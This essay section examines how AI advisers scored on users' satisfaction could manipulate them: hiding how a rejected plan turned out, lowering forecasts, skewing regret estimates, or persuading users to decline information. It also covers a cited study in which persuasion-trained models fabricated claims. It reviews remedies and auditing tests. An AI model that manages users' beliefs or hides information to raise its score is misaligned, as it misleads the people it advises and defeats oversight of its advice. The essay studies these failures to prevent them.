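| | Average net value of a trip | Trips with a negative net value | Travellers worse off than if they had chosen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | Not applicable |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
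| Recommender with a regret limit | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Recommender that knows travellers' true tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The regret limit closed about half of the gap between the standard recommender and the one with perfect knowledge of tastes. The share of travellers made worse off also fell by about a fifth. The paper's text gives these figures as two-thirds and roughly 30%, but its tables don't support them. The best limit was a loose one, at the 95th percentile of the regret the standard recommender produced. Stricter limits removed too many good suggestions and left travellers to their own choices, which were often worse.

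The simulation could calculate what each traveller would have experienced without the recommendation, but a real recommender has to estimate it. Uğurel and Yabe's recommender estimates regret by comparing an option with the other candidates it would have suggested, using its own estimates of their value. If the recommender overlooks the best restaurant in town, that restaurant adds nothing to the estimated regret.

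Rewarding a system for low estimated regret creates a new way to cheat if the system can influence the estimates. Suppose the adviser lowers its estimate of B's good result from 120 to 90. The expected regret of A falls from 35 to 20, while B's stays at 25, so A now looks better. Users who take A never find out that the estimate was wrong. To prevent this, someone else would have to estimate the alternatives and sometimes check those estimates against the results of people who chose B. That is feasible for insurance, where an insurer can apply both plans' rules to the same medical bills, but much harder for careers or marriages.

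### Collecting ratings after revealing every result

Users can also do the scoring themselves after learning how every option turned out. Liang and colleagues tried this with simulated customers and found that full information brought the customers' ratings into line with their true utility. In the two-plan example, users who took A and learn B's result give an average rating of 32.5, compared with 47.5 from users who took B, so the adviser learns to recommend B.

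This approach distresses people who took A. Learning B's result lowers their ratings by 17.5 on average, and by 35 when B succeeds. A company could limit the distress by revealing B's result to only one user in ten, but if it averaged ratings from everyone who took A, the score would be 50 − 0.1 × 17.5 = 48.25. That is still above B's 47.5, so the adviser would continue to recommend A. The company would have to train only on ratings from users who learned both results. It would also have to choose those users at random after the adviser had given its advice, or the adviser could learn to treat them differently.

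If users can opt out, those whom regret hurts most will probably do so, and the remaining ratings will understate regret. Forcing users to take part would be worse. Simulated users avoid the distress, but someone then has to check that they react like real people.

Learning how the rejected option would have turned out may help people as well as hurt them. Zeelenberg describes an experiment by Taylor in which participants ran a trucking company and chose between a bridge and a tunnel for each delivery. They were late half the time, whichever they chose. After some delays, they learned that the other route would have been faster, and after others that it was delayed too. They later overestimated how many of their delays were of the first kind, where the other route was faster, and underestimated how many were of the second. Zeelenberg sees this as evidence that regret helps people remember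 avoidable mistakes. But overestimating how often those mistakes occurred could also lead participants to change routes for no good reason.

The reveal should be outside the adviser's control, because an adviser that writes the report can describe B's success as a fluke or put it on the last page. Even if the report is neutral, the adviser still has an incentive to lower expectations, because a user who knows both results can still be pleased that her own was better than the adviser forecast. It might help if the survey asked which plan she would recommend to someone in the position she was in before she chose, instead of how satisfied she is. Her feelings might still affect her answer, but she would be judging the advice.

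### Fixing what the adviser reports

A simpler remedy is to take the disclosure decision away from the adviser. For example, a regulator could require insurers to send every customer a year-end statement of what each plan would have cost. The adviser could then no longer raise its score by leaving out the comparison.

The content of the disclosure rule matters as much as who sets it. If the rule is that nobody ever learns B's result, an adviser scored on users' feelings still recommends A, even though it has no control over disclosure. A privacy rule or a short standard form could therefore distort the advice without anyone intending it.

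A fixed rule also gives up tact, because it sends the same statement to a customer who is curious about her bills and to one whose husband has just died. The rule covers only the statement, so an assistant that talks to the customer every day could still tell her that the comparison is unreliable, or lower her expectations before the statement arrives.

### Removing credit for effects on beliefs

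Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing how the score is calculated instead of restricting what the system can do. They start from a causal influence diagram, which has one node for each decision, one for each thing the decision might affect, and one for the score. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. For the adviser, two of the paths are

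- recommended plan → money received → feeling → score
- report → belief about plan B → feeling → score

The adviser can have an incentive to control something only if the diagram has a path from the decision through that thing to the score. Here, both the money and the belief are on such paths. The designer wants to keep the incentive to control the money and remove the incentive to control the belief.

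Farquhar and colleagues do this by scoring each action as if it had no effect on the part of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means. They call this part delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately changing it. In simplified form,

training score of action a = U(a, Z under the default action),

where U is the ordinary score and Z is the delicate part. The action has its real effects on everything else, while Z takes the value it would have had if the system had done something standard instead.

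Suppose the user has taken A and the default action is to report B's result. If the adviser hides the result, the calculation still counts the regret she would have felt on learning it, so A scores 32.5 whether the adviser hides it or not. If the default is silence, A scores 50 either way. Hiding the result gains nothing under either default, but the adviser recommends B when the default is to report and A when the default is silence.

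Farquhar and colleagues regard the behaviour of a trusted policy as the most principled default. When a trusted policy is too difficult to simulate, they suggest using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or keeping that part as it was at the start. For an adviser, keeping it fixed would mean assuming that the user never learns anything new about B, which is the wrong default if she ought to hear B's result.

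Cutting every path through beliefs would also make the adviser useless, because advice helps people by changing what they believe before they choose. A user who learns that B pays more on average may take it and end up with more money, and the adviser should get credit for that. The designer would have to keep the arrow from her expectations to her choice and cut the one from her expectations to her later disappointment. Path-specific objectives can in principle do this, but only if the diagram is drawn correctly.

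#### Evidence from simulations

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated recommenders that predicted which articles people would click. People became more interested in whatever they saw, so a recommender could make them easier to predict by narrowing their tastes. Treating those tastes as delicate slowed the change with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But tastes still changed, and even a recommender that picked articles at random changed them somewhat. The method removes the incentive to cause an effect, but the effect may still happen. For example, an adviser with no incentive to hide B's result might still leave it out because short reports score well for clarity.

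Experiments that reward changes in belief show what this method tries to prevent. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small language models to shift a simulated listener's beliefs, with no reward for honesty. On one set of test cases with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. This doesn't test the remedy, but it suggests that rewarding a model for changing beliefs can quickly teach it to invent facts.

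Real advisers present two further difficulties. First, Farquhar and colleagues note that ordinary experiments in their setting can't measure path-specific effects that extend beyond a single step, because nobody can observe a person acting on one set of facts while holding the beliefs that another set would have produced. The designer therefore needs a simulation or extra assumptions. Second, beliefs are hard to observe, and deciding which ones to treat as delicate is an ethical question.

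Shortening the system's horizon is a cruder way to cut some of the same paths. *MONA* (2025) analyses a training method in which each action earns credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. It applies the same test to the causal diagram and proves that the system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. An adviser trained this way would have no reason to give a low forecast in January to improve a survey in December. It could still gain by leaving B out of a report that the user rates immediately, and an overseer who likes cautious forecasts might approve of the low one.

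### Letting users decide what they will hear

All of these remedies treat users alike, though some want to know about the alternative and others don't. An adviser could ask each person, before she chooses a plan, whether she wants to hear later how the other one turned out. About one in seven participants in Cerrone and colleagues' ball experiment did a tedious task to avoid a result, and asking them would have spared them the task. Withholding the result by default would be a poor substitute for asking, since most participants wanted to look.

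The adviser has to ask users whether they want to hear the results before anyone knows them. If it asked only when B had done well, the question itself would reveal that. It also has to ask every user, in words someone else wrote, because an adviser scored on users' feelings raises its score whenever it persuades someone not to hear the results.

Even a user's honest request not to hear B's result can change the recommendation. An adviser scored on her feelings will then recommend A, and she may not realise that she has also given up 10 on average. Zeelenberg quotes the decision theorist Rakesh Sarin, who thought that concerns such as regret belong in the analysis but that someone should point out the economic cost of avoiding them. Here that might mean telling her, "Plan B pays 10 more on average, but if it fails, you'll know that A would have paid 50." If she still wants A and silence,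 she has good reason to choose them.

This only works if the woman with the broken hip understands what she is giving up. Her preference for silence may also make her next decision worse. If she never learns that the other insurance plan would have saved her $2,100, she may renew the wrong one. The assistant could use the information without stating it, by recommending a plan for next year based on the bills it now expects. She might guess from the recommendation that the other plan would have saved her money, but she would still benefit from the information.

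She could also change her mind. Keeping the result and letting her look at it whenever she likes would be easy, but deciding what to do would be harder if she had asked the assistant in January to refuse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then asks it to order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier instruction or her new request.

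### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when its actions can change how a person judges those actions. They tested the definitions on small examples. In one, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would welcome them if the system led him to believe them.

| Definition | Judgement that counts | Main weakness |
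|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that improves her final opinion |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can keep her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | Her judgement as it would have developed without the AI | Can still permit unwanted influence, and gives no credit for helping her judge better |
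| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Can leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's about the next step only | Still permits some influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which is correct |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every judgement she could come to hold | Often allows only inaction |

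The last definition requires the system to do at least as well as inaction by every standard the person could come to hold. Carroll and colleagues designed it to allow helpful influence, but in the conspiracy example inaction is the only option that meets it. They conclude that all eight definitions risk either unwanted influence or too much caution.

Carroll and colleagues use simple examples, which show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. The definitions failed even though the researchers assumed that the designer knew exactly how a person's judgements would change, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve the problem.

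#### From preferences to feelings

The result formally covers feelings, because Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and emotions, as well as preferences, in a person's cognitive state. A satisfaction survey given after the results resembles the final-reward definition, and an adviser can improve the answers by hiding B. But Carroll and colleagues think it strange to treat a change in beliefs as a change in what someone values. They suggest that a designer could judge outcomes as the person would if her beliefs were correct.

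That option is more useful for regret than for Bob's interest in conspiracy theories. Whether plan B paid 120 is a matter of fact, while there may be no agreed answer to what Bob should want to watch. If the plans are judged with correct beliefs, B scores higher than A on average, whatever the adviser reports. False forecasts and invented excuses stop raising the score for the same reason. So when feelings depend on a false belief about something that can be checked, designers have a solution that the eight definitions don't offer for preferences in general.

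Silence is harder to deal with, because a user who took A and has heard nothing about B may have no false beliefs. Her calm is a real part of her life, and judging her as if she knew B's result would penalise the adviser for regret she never felt. If she asked not to know, it would also penalise the adviser for respecting her request. The cautious definitions don't settle this either, because they compare the system with inaction, and it isn't clear what inaction means here. Doing nothing leaves her informed if the insurer normally sends a comparison, and uninformed if it doesn't.

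An adviser could also change how much she minds regret, for example by encouraging her over several months to stop comparing and be content with what she has. That could be good for her, and some therapists give similar advice, but it would also make her easier to satisfy with a bad plan. Because this changes what she cares about, Carroll and colleagues' result applies in full, and correcting her beliefs about B wouldn't reverse the change.

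### Telling considerate silence from manipulation

Suppose an auditor finds that an adviser often doesn't mention how the options users passed up turned out. The adviser may leave this out because users don't want to know, or because doing so improves its score. The auditor can find out which by replaying the same case several times and changing one detail at a time.

The auditor should first change B's result. A considerate adviser follows the user's request to hear the result or not, whether B paid 120 or 0. An adviser that reports B's failures and omits its successes is managing her feelings. The auditor should also change whether a satisfaction survey follows the report, because a user's wish not to know doesn't depend on the survey date. If the adviser reports less just before surveys, its score is a more likely explanation than kindness.

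An adviser that tells nobody anything would pass both comparisons among users who prefer silence, so the auditor needs to include people who asked to know. The auditor also needs to check the recommendation itself. If a user's request for silence switches the advice from B to A and the adviser doesn't mention what she gives up with A, it has used her request to recommend a worse plan.

The remaining case is an adviser that shapes users' wishes and then follows them exactly. To detect this, the company could randomly assign some users to answer a fixed, neutral question about what they want to be told, and let the adviser discuss the choice with the rest. If 15% of the first group and 60% of the second chose not to be told, the adviser would have persuaded many people to decline information they would otherwise have wanted, though perhaps with good arguments. An auditor could check whether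 the arguments were good by telling both groups exactly what they would lose by not being told and asking again.
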